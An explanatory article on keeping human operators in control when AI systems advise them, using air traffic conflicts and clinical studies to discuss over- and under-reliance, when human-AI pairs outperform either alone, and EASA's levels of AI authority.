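# AI as a teammate: keeping operators in control of decisions when an AI advises them

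## What it means for an AI to advise an operator as a teammate

Human-AI teaming is work that people and AI systems do together and that depends on contributions from both. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written mainly with military operations in mind, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The idea of a machine teammate goes back to at least the 1990s, but most of the research is recent. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 in fields that include aviation, medicine, defence and video games.

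In several kinds of expert work, an AI proposes a specific action or judgement, here called an advisory, and a trained person accepts, changes or rejects it. That person, the operator, may be an air traffic controller, a pilot or a physician, and remains responsible for the decision.

### An air traffic conflict

An air traffic controller is typically responsible for keeping aircraft apart in one region of airspace, called a sector. The smallest distance the rules allow between aircraft is the separation minimum. FAA's *Radar Separation* sets it at 5 nautical miles for most en route traffic in the United States, and at 3 in some airspace close to a radar. Aircraft may pass closer horizontally if there is enough height between them. Airservices Australia gives the vertical standard as 1,000 feet for large passenger aircraft up to 29,000 feet. A conflict is a predicted breach of these minima.

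Take a case from SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, part of an online library of aviation safety. Two aircraft at the same level fly towards a point where their tracks cross. Aircraft A is 100 nautical miles from that point at 400 knots and will reach it in 15 minutes. Aircraft B is 120 miles away at 460 knots. B has 20 miles more to fly but gains a mile every minute, so the distance between them when A reaches the crossing point is

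D = (120 − 100) + (400 − 460) × 0.25 = 5 nautical miles.

B is still approaching the crossing point as A leaves it, so the gap, which looks just sufficient then, keeps shrinking for a short while. It is smallest at the closest point of approach. If the tracks cross at a right angle and there is no wind, the distance there is D × 400 / √(400² + 460²), or about 3.3 miles, so the controller has to act.

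One remedy is a vector, an instruction to fly a particular heading. Suppose that A is approaching from B's left and the AI proposes turning B left by 5 degrees. Controllers usually turn the aircraft that would reach the crossing point later, and SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* says they "aim" it at the other aircraft's current position so that it passes behind. If the pilot turns at once, the two aircraft will pass about 11 miles apart. A turn of 5 degrees to the right would be just as easy to issue, but it would take B in front of A with only about 4.5 miles between them. The AI would be wrong to propose that turn, and a busy controller might not see the mistake at a glance.

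The controller also has limited time to check an advisory, because every minute spent checking makes the eventual manoeuvre larger. According to SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*, a heading change of 5 degrees moves an aircraft about 6 miles sideways after ten minutes, but a conflict three or four minutes away may need a turn of 20 degrees or more.

### Accepting and rejecting

If the controller can only accept or reject an advisory, there are four possible outcomes. Accepting the left turn, which is correct, and rejecting the right turn, which is wrong, are both appropriate reliance. Accepting the right turn is over-reliance, because the controller follows a wrong advisory. Rejecting the left turn is under-reliance, because the controller dismisses a correct one. A designer cannot fix both errors simply by making operators trust the system more or less, because a controller who accepts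 every advisory will follow all the wrong ones, and one who rejects every advisory will lose all the correct ones.

This scheme leaves out what the controller thought before responding to the advisory. Controllers can solve a conflict by changing an aircraft's heading, level or speed, and an experienced controller may well have a plan before the advisory appears. Including that first judgement separates cases that the four outcomes combine.

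| Operator's first judgement | Advisory | If the operator accepts | If the operator rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, same solution | The sound plan goes ahead | The operator abandons a sound plan |
| Right | Right, different solution | A sound plan goes ahead | The operator's own plan works as well |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance: the AI has made the decision worse | The sound plan goes ahead |
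| Wrong | Right | The AI has corrected an error | Under-reliance: the error may stand |
| Wrong | Wrong, same solution | Over-reliance: agreement has hidden the error | The operator must find another plan |
| Wrong | Wrong, different solution | Over-reliance: one error replaces another | The operator must find another plan |

Agreement between operator and AI is reassuring, but how reassuring it should be depends on how independent the two judgements are. If controller and software both work from a flight path that nobody has updated since the pilot turned to avoid a storm, they can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement is harder to read than it looks, too. The controller may have meant to climb B by 1,000 feet when the AI proposed the left turn, and both plans may be safe. A strict count would record the controller's refusal as under-reliance, although nobody has lost anything by it. The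 cases in which the AI can change the result for better or worse are those where one party is right and the other wrong, and there the controller must work out which is which. (When the advisory arrives before the controller has looked at the traffic, there may be no first judgement to compare it with.)

Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, which can lead to over-reliance. Over-reliance and automation bias can each occur without the other. A controller who checks the advised right turn, miscalculates the geometry and wrongly accepts it has over-relied without showing automation bias. Another who accepts left turns all afternoon without checking them shows the bias, but the record will contain no error until an advisory is wrong.

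An operator is in the decision loop when they understand the situation, form a judgement and can still change the outcome. The National Academies committee says that people who are out of the loop when working with automation are slower to detect a problem and slower to understand it once they detect it. Good automation can make this worse. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know to take over.

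An operator needs more than a "reject" button to stay in control. A NATO working group, which the National Academies committee cites, listed what a person needs for meaningful control of an AI system: freedom of choice, a way to affect what the system does, time to use it, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. A controller with three minutes left and several other pilots calling may have freedom of choice and a way to affect the system, but lack the other three.

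### Transparency and explanation

Transparency and explanation meet different needs, though writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. Transparency is how much a system shows of what it is doing and how it works. For the advisory above, the display might show the predicted paths of A and B, the other traffic the software has considered, and how uncertain the forecast is. An explanation gives the operator the reason the AI proposed this action and not another. In this case, a left turn takes B behind A with 11 miles to spare, while the same turn to the right leaves less than 5.

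The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of the system's actions, from explainability, which gives a backward-looking account of the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee thinks operators under time pressure will decide mainly on what the display shows, and explanations will mostly improve their mental model of the system (their working idea of how it behaves) for the next occasion. With enough time, both can inform the decision itself. The categories overlap somewhat, since a display that compares the two turns also gives a reason for choosing one.

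Showing operators more information about an AI system can help them reject its wrong proposals more than it helps them accept its correct ones. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) that the committee describes, adding information about the system's uncertainty improved correct rejections by 14% and correct use of its proposals by 2%.

### From tool to teammate

Software that suggests turns to air traffic controllers already exists. Some control centres have a Tactical Controller Tool, which calculates whether two aircraft will come too close and, according to SKYbrary, may include a suggested vector. The controller normally activates it for a particular pair of aircraft. The tool is useful in the way a calculator is, and the case for calling a more capable system a teammate rests on what that system does that a calculator doesn't.

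The main condition for being a teammate is interdependent work. In the team research that the National Academies committee draws on, team members have their own roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. A soldier may rely heavily on a map or a helmet without forming a team with it. Several people who each report separately to a superior officer and wait for separate orders are not a team either. On this account, an AI is a teammate only if it can work interdependently and with some autonomy. In the controller's sector, this could mean that the software detects the conflict unprompted, while its proposal depends on something that only the controller has heard, such as a pilot's request to climb.

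A controller and the software advising them may both aim for safe separation but weigh other things differently. One may favor a turn because it saves fuel, while the other favors a change of level because it may need less monitoring. The National Academies committee says that effective teammates need aligned goals, but admits that it is unclear what alignment means here. Its working answer is that team members may have different individual goals as long as these don't conflict and everyone understands the overall goal.

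Teamwork also involves communication in both directions. NASA researchers, whose work the National Academies committee summarises, proposed that people and automation should exchange information about goals and reasons, that the automation should show what it is doing and why, and that the operator should be able to decide who does which task as conditions change. A controller could then tell the system that B must stay clear of a neighbouring sector and get a revised proposal.

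An AI teammate has to anticipate what information people need, as well as communicate with them. The National Academies committee describes a study of crews controlling a remotely piloted aircraft, in which a synthetic teammate communicated with two people in restricted natural language but did not anticipate what they needed to know. They had to ask for information, which delayed their work on targets. Over time they also stopped anticipating what their teammates needed, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. This is a good reason to make teamwork a design requirement, because a test of the software's language alone would have missed the failure.

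An AI adviser can fall anywhere between a tool and a teammate. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, place AI systems along a range according to how much they adapt and act on their own initiative. At one end, a fixed aid gives recommendations that people may take or ignore. Further along, a system adjusts its suggestions to what people do. Kargarnovin and colleagues go further, writing in the introduction to their review that people should stop viewing AI as a tool and see it as a "genuine teammate". That is not a finding of the review, which supports the more modest claim that teaming works best when users can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate to it.

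### The dispute over the word

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate". Computers are not legally or morally responsible participants, and he thinks they never will be. Neil Armstrong used a great deal of automation to land the Lunar Module, but he was in charge and the module was not his partner. Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertool" and "tele-bot" (a device under human control) because they make clear who is responsible for the result.

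He also worries about how the word affects users, and cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that human-like robots can lead people to misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect responsibility from them, and misunderstand their purpose. For an operator, the danger is misplaced trust. A controller who thinks of the software as a colleague may assume it has noticed the storm because a colleague would have.

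Designers can be misled as well. Shneiderman describes a team that built a rescue robot to send its operators text messages about what its camera was picking up, though they would have learned more, and faster, from the picture itself. The designers had copied how a person reports instead of using the robot's ability to send the picture.

The National Academies committee grants that these arguments have merit and that current AI falls well short of an effective teammate. It still uses the word because of what it requires of designers. Teams do well partly because members back each other up and adapt when conditions change, and the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable. In the committee's view, a teammate doesn't have to be human to do this. Soldiers have long worked with animals, and nobody expects a search dog to search as a human would. The committee also says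 that giving AI human-like features is misleading, and that treating an AI as a teammate doesn't imply any loss of human control. Gonzalez and colleagues similarly use "teaming" to mean a process of collaboration, without implying human-like agency. Since an AI cannot bear responsibility, people must set the goals and approve consequential decisions.

The two sides hardly differ, then, on responsibility. They still disagree about the effects of the word "teammate", and here the reply is only partly convincing, because controllers may still take the word to mean a person even if a committee defines it otherwise. On the other hand, several of Shneiderman's best examples are machines that carry out what a human has already chosen. The da Vinci surgical robot, for instance, moves instruments as the surgeon guides them and does not propose where to cut. An AI that volunteers a solution raises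 questions of timing, disagreement and mutual correction, and thinking of it as a powerful tool does little to bring these out. It seems sensible to use research on teams when deciding what the system must do, but to avoid describing it to operators as a colleague.

In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues criticise "teaming" for a different reason. They think the term suggests too much separation. As they describe it, teaming usually divides tasks between the human and the AI, often in a fixed way. They propose a "human-AI hybrid", an integrated unit in which the division of tasks changes with the situation and the two adapt to each other over time. The software might learn that one controller prefers changes of level to changes of heading, or take on more tasks when signs of stress in the controller's voice or eye movements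 suggest overload. The controller can still accept, reject or modify a proposal, and keeps the final decision.

The criticism that teaming relies on fixed roles applies to some accounts more than others. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend dividing up roles, but NASA's principles already call for an operator who can reassign tasks during the work. Pham and colleagues offer a concept and a research agenda but report no trial with controllers, so it is still an open question whether changing roles during the work works better than keeping them fixed.

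It matters whether the person or the system changes the level of automation. The National Academies committee distinguishes adaptable automation, whose level a person changes during operation, from adaptive automation, which changes its own level according to the time, the person's state or some other condition. The hybrid proposal includes both. A controller who hands over a task knows that the software has it, but adaptive software could take over routine conflicts just when the controller is too busy to notice. If the controller then looked back at aircraft B, they would have to find out whether it had already been told to turn. European regulators' levels of AI authority address part of this problem by specifying what the human and the system may each decide and do.

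## Check whether operator and AI together can beat either alone

An operator may make better decisions with an AI's advice than without it, but still worse ones than the AI would make alone. The stricter standard of complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, requires the operator and AI together to outperform whichever of them does better alone.

An operator and an AI might do better together than either alone because they have different information and process it differently. In air traffic control, software can compare every pair of aircraft in a sector every few seconds, as well at the end of a night shift as at the start. The controller may have heard a pilot mention a storm ahead and expect a request to turn. If these differences mean that they make mistakes on different cases, a joint decision could avoid the mistakes of both.

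The idea is older than AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, while machines were better at computation, routine repetition and quick responses. In a similar modern table by Gonzalez and colleagues, people contribute moral judgement and reflection but miss routine errors when tired, while AI checks consistently but can be wrong with great confidence.

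Lists like these help a designer give each task to the party that does it better. But with an advisory, the operator and the AI both work on the same task, and the operator has to choose between two answers. Knowing that people are generally good at improvising doesn't help a controller decide whether they or the AI is right about the two aircraft on the screen.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose a controller and an AI separately judge, for each of 1,000 pairs of aircraft, whether the two aircraft will lose separation if nobody intervenes. These invented results show how often each is right.

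| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| Operator wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 cases, the operator alone gets 850 right and the AI alone gets 900. Someone who always chose the right answer when either of them had it would get 970. Choosing between them can't fix the other 30, because both get those wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 15 cases (15% of the AI's 100 errors), so they share some weaknesses.

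No real operator is a perfect chooser. Let *a* be the share of the 120 "only AI right" cases in which the operator sides with the AI, and *h* the share of the 70 "only operator right" cases in which the operator holds firm. If the operator keeps the shared answer whenever the two agree, the pair scores

780 + 120*a* + 70*h*.

That is more than the AI's 900 only if

70*h* > 120(1 − *a*).

On the left are the AI's errors that the operator corrects, and on the right the AI's correct answers that the operator throws away.

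Suppose one controller accepts 90% of the AI's correct answers in the first group and holds firm in half of the second. The pair scores 780 + 108 + 35 = 923, which is better than either the controller or the AI alone. If another controller accepts 60% and holds firm in 60%, the pair scores 780 + 72 + 42 = 894, which is better than the controller alone but worse than the AI. The second controller corrects 7 more of the AI's errors than the first but rejects 36 more of its correct answers.

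Changing how much the operator trusts the AI overall cannot make the pair score higher than the better of the two alone. If a controller cannot tell who is right in a disagreement and sides with the AI in a fixed share *p* of them, the pair scores 850 + 50*p*, which is at most 900, the AI's own score. To beat this AI, the controller must be more than 1.7 times as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong (120 divided by 70). That requires some sign of which disagreements they are right about, such as information the AI lacks or a known weakness in the software.

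### What changes as the AI improves

Now suppose a new version of the AI makes 40 errors instead of 100, while the controller is as accurate as before. Both are right in 830 cases, only the controller in 20, only the AI in 130, and neither in 20. The AI alone gets 960 cases right, and a perfect chooser would get 980.

With the upgraded AI, the first controller still accepts 90% of the AI's correct answers in disagreements and holds firm in half of the cases where it is wrong. The pair now gets 957 answers right and makes 43 errors, down from 77, but the AI alone would have made only 40. To beat the AI while correcting half of its remaining errors, the controller would have to accept more than 92% of its correct answers in disagreements, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that the controller could wrongly reject.

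*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. It splits the effect of advice into the value of the information the AI adds to the person's own and a penalty for using the advice badly. The penalty studied is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though it partly rests on evidence they have already used. For example, a controller who sees two tracks converging might feel twice as sure after receiving a software warning based on those same tracks.

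In their model, the outcome depends on overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. When overlap is low, the pair does best until the AI improves enough to do better alone. When overlap is intermediate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one makes the pair the best option, and a still better one does best alone. When overlap is high, the pair is never the best option, and the person does best alone until the AI alone does better.

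The AI alone eventually does best in all three patterns, but only because the model assumes that people's skill at using advice stays constant while the AI improves. Someone who perfectly combined their own view with the AI's would never do worse than either alone. Under this model, designers can therefore work on finding information that the AI doesn't have and on training operators to recognise when the AI's view adds nothing new to theirs.

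### The condition in clinical data

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that the condition in the example holds for two-way decisions in general. If the AI is more accurate, and the final decision follows the shared answer whenever the two agree, the pair beats either alone exactly when the person's correct overrides outnumber the incorrect ones, a condition they call Human Correction. If the person is more accurate, correct switches to the AI's answer must outnumber incorrect ones, which in the example's notation is 120*a* > 70(1 − *h*).

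People sometimes abandon an answer on which they and the AI agree, so the proof also has a version that doesn't assume they keep it. In that version, correct corrections must outnumber incorrect ones by enough to outweigh any net loss from abandoning shared answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that when there are more than two options, the pair may also settle on an answer that neither first proposed. For example, a controller who wanted to climb one aircraft and sees the AI propose a turn might realise that a change of speed is better than both.

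Campagner and colleagues apply their conditions to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The accuracy figures below are theirs, and the values of *a* and *h* follow from their published counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | *a* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
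| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The pair was more accurate than either alone in the last three studies, where the unaided clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. It did worse than the AI alone in the four studies where the AI was stronger. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from a study with only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

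In the four failures, clinicians seem to have had more trouble accepting the AI's correct answers than resisting its wrong ones. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians who had been right kept their answer about 85% of the time or more in all four cases, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. This seems at odds with the paper's description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. The radiologists reading knee scans correctly overrode the AI 202 times and incorrectly overrode it 238 times. If they had accepted 30% of its correct answers in these disagreements instead of 16%, with everything else unchanged, their correct overrides would have just outnumbered the incorrect ones.

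So an operator and AI together can fail because the operator rejects good advice, as well as because the operator accepts bad advice. The procedure may have encouraged the clinicians to reject advice, since they had already committed to a diagnosis when it arrived. Most of the studies also used a simulated AI.

### What pairs achieve on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known study of how often pairs succeed. It is a meta-analysis that pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

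On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two parties (*g* = −0.23). They did worse than the better party when people chose among a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and better when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though the gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Most advisories to controllers and physicians involve choosing among fixed options.

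Relative skill made a larger difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When classifying bird pictures, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

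These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but the same pattern appears with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) set up AI agents that search for new experiments, extract their results and update the pooled estimates. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

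The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the human contribution improved the result. The automated method also brings risks, since the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work between them. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate subtasks in advance. The newer result is exploratory, but it fits the arithmetic, because a person who handles a subtask that the AI does badly doesn't have to overrule the AI's advice on it.

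In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the averages are too pessimistic. They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Synergy tended to be higher in those conditions, most clearly when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, the estimate was positive but uncertain when participants got feedback (*g* = 0.30) and clearly negative when they didn't (*g* = −0.31).

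None of the 74 papers directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. But the criticism is fair, because operators can hardly learn when to overrule the AI without finding out who was right. This is difficult in air traffic control, where a controller who turns an aircraft away from a predicted conflict never sees whether the conflict would have happened. Someone would have to work that out afterwards from recorded tracks.

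*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors could be avoided by choosing well between human and AI answers. It collected judgements on 3,957 questions, many of which involved checking an AI's behaviour, such as whether a planned action was unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions only the people were right, and on 15.5% only the AI was. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0%, almost 13 points above the AI alone.

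Those points were hard to gain in practice. When people saw three candidate answers from the AI before responding, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions it had got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it had got right. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and don't prove that the assistance caused the change. They also tried having software choose between the two parties' answers, mostly by comparing how confident each party was. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better party alone. When people and AI make different errors, together they could outperform either alone, but in these tests neither people nor software could reliably tell which party was wrong.

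### Face matching and court files

Two experiments from 2026 had different results, and the contrast suggests what a person needs to correct an AI. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man. In most conditions, participants also saw the answer from face-recognition software that was right about 93% of the time. In the first of three experiments, they did better with the software than without it, at least when they believed it was highly accurate or didn't know its accuracy. As a group, though, they never did better than the software alone.

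In the first experiment, participants were less accurate when the software was wrong than when they worked unaided, which is a sign of over-reliance. But they also rejected some of its correct verdicts. Each block of 48 pairs contained only three or four software errors, so a participant who rejected four correct verdicts could not beat the software even by catching every error.

Changing how the advice was presented made little difference. Kokje and colleagues told participants that the software was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, and found no significant differences between the three. In another experiment, adding a score for how similar the faces were raised performance by about 1%, and only when the software was right. Some individuals did beat the software, but they may not have needed its help. Of the 94 participants in the first experiment, 30 beat it with no advice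 and 30 beat it with advice labelled 95% accurate.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which checking is easier. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that brings a case when the other party doesn't respond. Courts must check that the claim meets legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles does this for as many as 30,000 debt cases a year, spending about four minutes on each. The researchers built an assistant that states whether each requirement is met and cites the supporting lines in the case files. They had 66 law students review cases with or without it.

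Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. For the debtor's address, for example, unaided students were right 85% of the time, the assistant alone 89%, and students with the assistant 92%. The assistant alone did better only at checking whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, scoring 93% against 91% for students using it. Those students followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's errors.

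The citations may explain the better result. A student who doubts a recommendation about a payment date can open the cited page and read the date, which is faster than searching about 55 pages of documents for it. Someone who doubts a face-matching verdict can only look again at the same two photographs. For a controller, the equivalent of a citation might be the predicted closest distance between two aircraft and the tracks used to calculate it.

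This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiments differed in many other ways, including the participants and how accurate people were without help. The court result is also weaker than it looks, because the pair beat the assistant by only one to three percentage points on each of the six requirements, and Worledge and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. They showed convincingly that the assistant improves human review, but they have yet to establish that human review improves on the assistant, although it likely does.

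### What the MASAI trial compares

In medicine, too, most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* report that AI helps. But the review also describes inconsistent definitions of effectiveness and a reliance on short-term measures of performance instead of patient outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening is a valuable exception because it followed women for two years after screening.

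In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each set of images. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the software also marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

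The final results cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept at most a 20% higher rate with AI. The confidence interval excludes an increase that large, so AI support was no worse by their standard, but the result doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

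For a health service deciding whether to replace standard double reading, this is strong evidence in favor of AI support. But no group of women had their images read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists and AI are complementary or the software would have done just as well alone.

According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, one AI system working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of test images. A review it cites found that AI did better than radiologists in reader studies, but about as well as the original readings in real screening programmes. There are good reasons not to let untested software screen women by itself, but researchers could estimate how well it would do alone, without putting anyone at risk, by running it on stored images from women whose later diagnoses they know.

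### What a weaker operator can add

All this supports the objection that as AI gets better, the operator has fewer errors to correct, and every wrong override does harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the human contribution can become. Participants answered 49.9% of the questions correctly and the AI 68.9%. On 8.9%, the participants were right and the AI was wrong, but combining the two sets of answers according to confidence raised accuracy to just 69.3%. When people saw the AI's two likeliest answers to the questions on which it was least confident, they did slightly better than the AI, but mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. Their improvement on questions the AI got wrong was not significant. The participants were members of the public rather than experts, so trained operators may well do better,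 but the objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

One reply is that operators can catch unusual cases that the AI misses. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Controllers meet such cases when an aircraft has an emergency or a pilot misunderstands an instruction. But people also see exceptions where there are none, as the radiologists in the knee study did when their wrong overrides outnumbered the right ones.

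Keeping the operator may still be justified if the unusual cases have the worst consequences. The 1,000-case table counts all errors equally, but a missed conflict is far more serious than an unnecessary turn. The first controller corrects ten of the improved AI's errors and wrongly overrides it in 13 cases. If the ten were missed conflicts and the 13 led only to unnecessary turns, the pair would be safer than the AI alone despite its lower score. A designer should weight each kind of error by how serious it is before comparing totals, and should not assume that the operator's corrections fall on the serious ones.

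A stronger reply is that the operator has information the AI lacks. This is the low-overlap case in the model by Amin and colleagues, and it gives the operator a specific reason to hold firm. A controller who has heard a pilot report engine trouble can know that the software's proposed climb is a bad idea, even if the software is better at predicting flight paths. Shi and colleagues provide some support. In their data, people's errors overlapped less with an AI's errors than a second AI's did, so a person was a more useful partner than another model. But this advantage can shrink if the controller enters the engine trouble into the system or the software learns to follow radio calls, because the AI can then take the problem into account too. The operator may then contribute more by supplying information than by judging the finished advisory.

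The last reply is that only people can bear responsibility for a decision. This is a reason to keep an operator even if the pair is less accurate than the AI, but it isn't evidence that the pair is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accept that beating the unaided person can be the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Measuring the AI alone is still useful then, because it shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping a person in charge. In the example with the improved AI, the loss is three decisions in 1,000. Most people would probably accept that for air traffic control, but whoever approves the system should know the figure, which can only come from a trial that measures *a* and *h* with the operators who will use the system.

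## Decide who decides and who acts

An air traffic controller can be responsible for a decision without making every part of it. Software could detect a conflict between two aircraft, choose a left turn for one of them and send the instruction to its pilot, while the controller approves each step or just watches. For every task, a designer has to decide who chooses the action, who carries it out, and who can stop or reverse it.

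### EASA's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a scale for this in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper is early, non-binding guidance for companies that want approval for an AI system. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The scale has three levels of systems, each with two parts.

| Level | Who chooses | Who carries it out | Who can override |
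|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The operator, using information from the AI | The operator | The operator can ignore the information |
| 1B, assistance | The operator, with options or a proposal from the AI | The operator | The operator can reject the proposal |
| 2A, cooperation | The operator, or the AI under the operator's direction | The AI | The operator, at every decision and action |
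| 2B, collaboration | The operator and the AI each make some decisions | Both | The operator, at every action |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The AI | The AI | The operator, for selected decisions, after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | The AI | The AI | Nobody |

EASA's scale also fits the two converging aircraft, though most of its examples come from the cockpit. At Level 1A, the display shows that A and B will pass 3.3 miles apart. At Level 1B, the software also proposes turning B left by 5 degrees, and the controller decides and radios the pilot. At Level 2A, the controller might choose the turn and have the software send it to the cockpit by data link. At Level 2B, the software might handle simple crossing conflicts while the controller deals with a storm, and they could divide the work differently as traffic builds. A Level 3A system would separate the traffic itself and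 alert the controller when something went wrong, and a Level 3B system would operate without a controller.

An AI that only advises is therefore Level 1B, even if it offers a single option. EASA's "human-AI teaming" begins at Level 2, where the AI may act by itself under the operator's oversight. Researchers use the term more loosely, and much of what they call teaming is Level 1B. A company that describes its advisory tool as a teammate should tell the regulator which meaning it intends, because the level affects how much evidence EASA expects. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

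The boundary between 1B and 2A is a little blurred. EASA says that at Level 1 the operator implements every action, but a note in the same paper allows some automatic implementation at that level. If a controller clicks "accept" and the software transmits the turn to B, Level 2A seems the better fit, since it includes systems that automatically carry out what a person has decided. The difference matters because a controller who reads the instruction over the radio and hears the pilot repeat it has two more chances to notice that "left" should have been "right".

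The level also depends on the most a system can do, even if it is currently doing less. It measures authority rather than how much harm an error could cause. A Level 1B tool that proposes the wrong turn to a busy controller could contribute to a collision. EASA addresses potential harm separately, through assurance levels that reflect how critical the software is. For now, it will not accept machine learning in air traffic components that need either of the two most demanding assurance levels.

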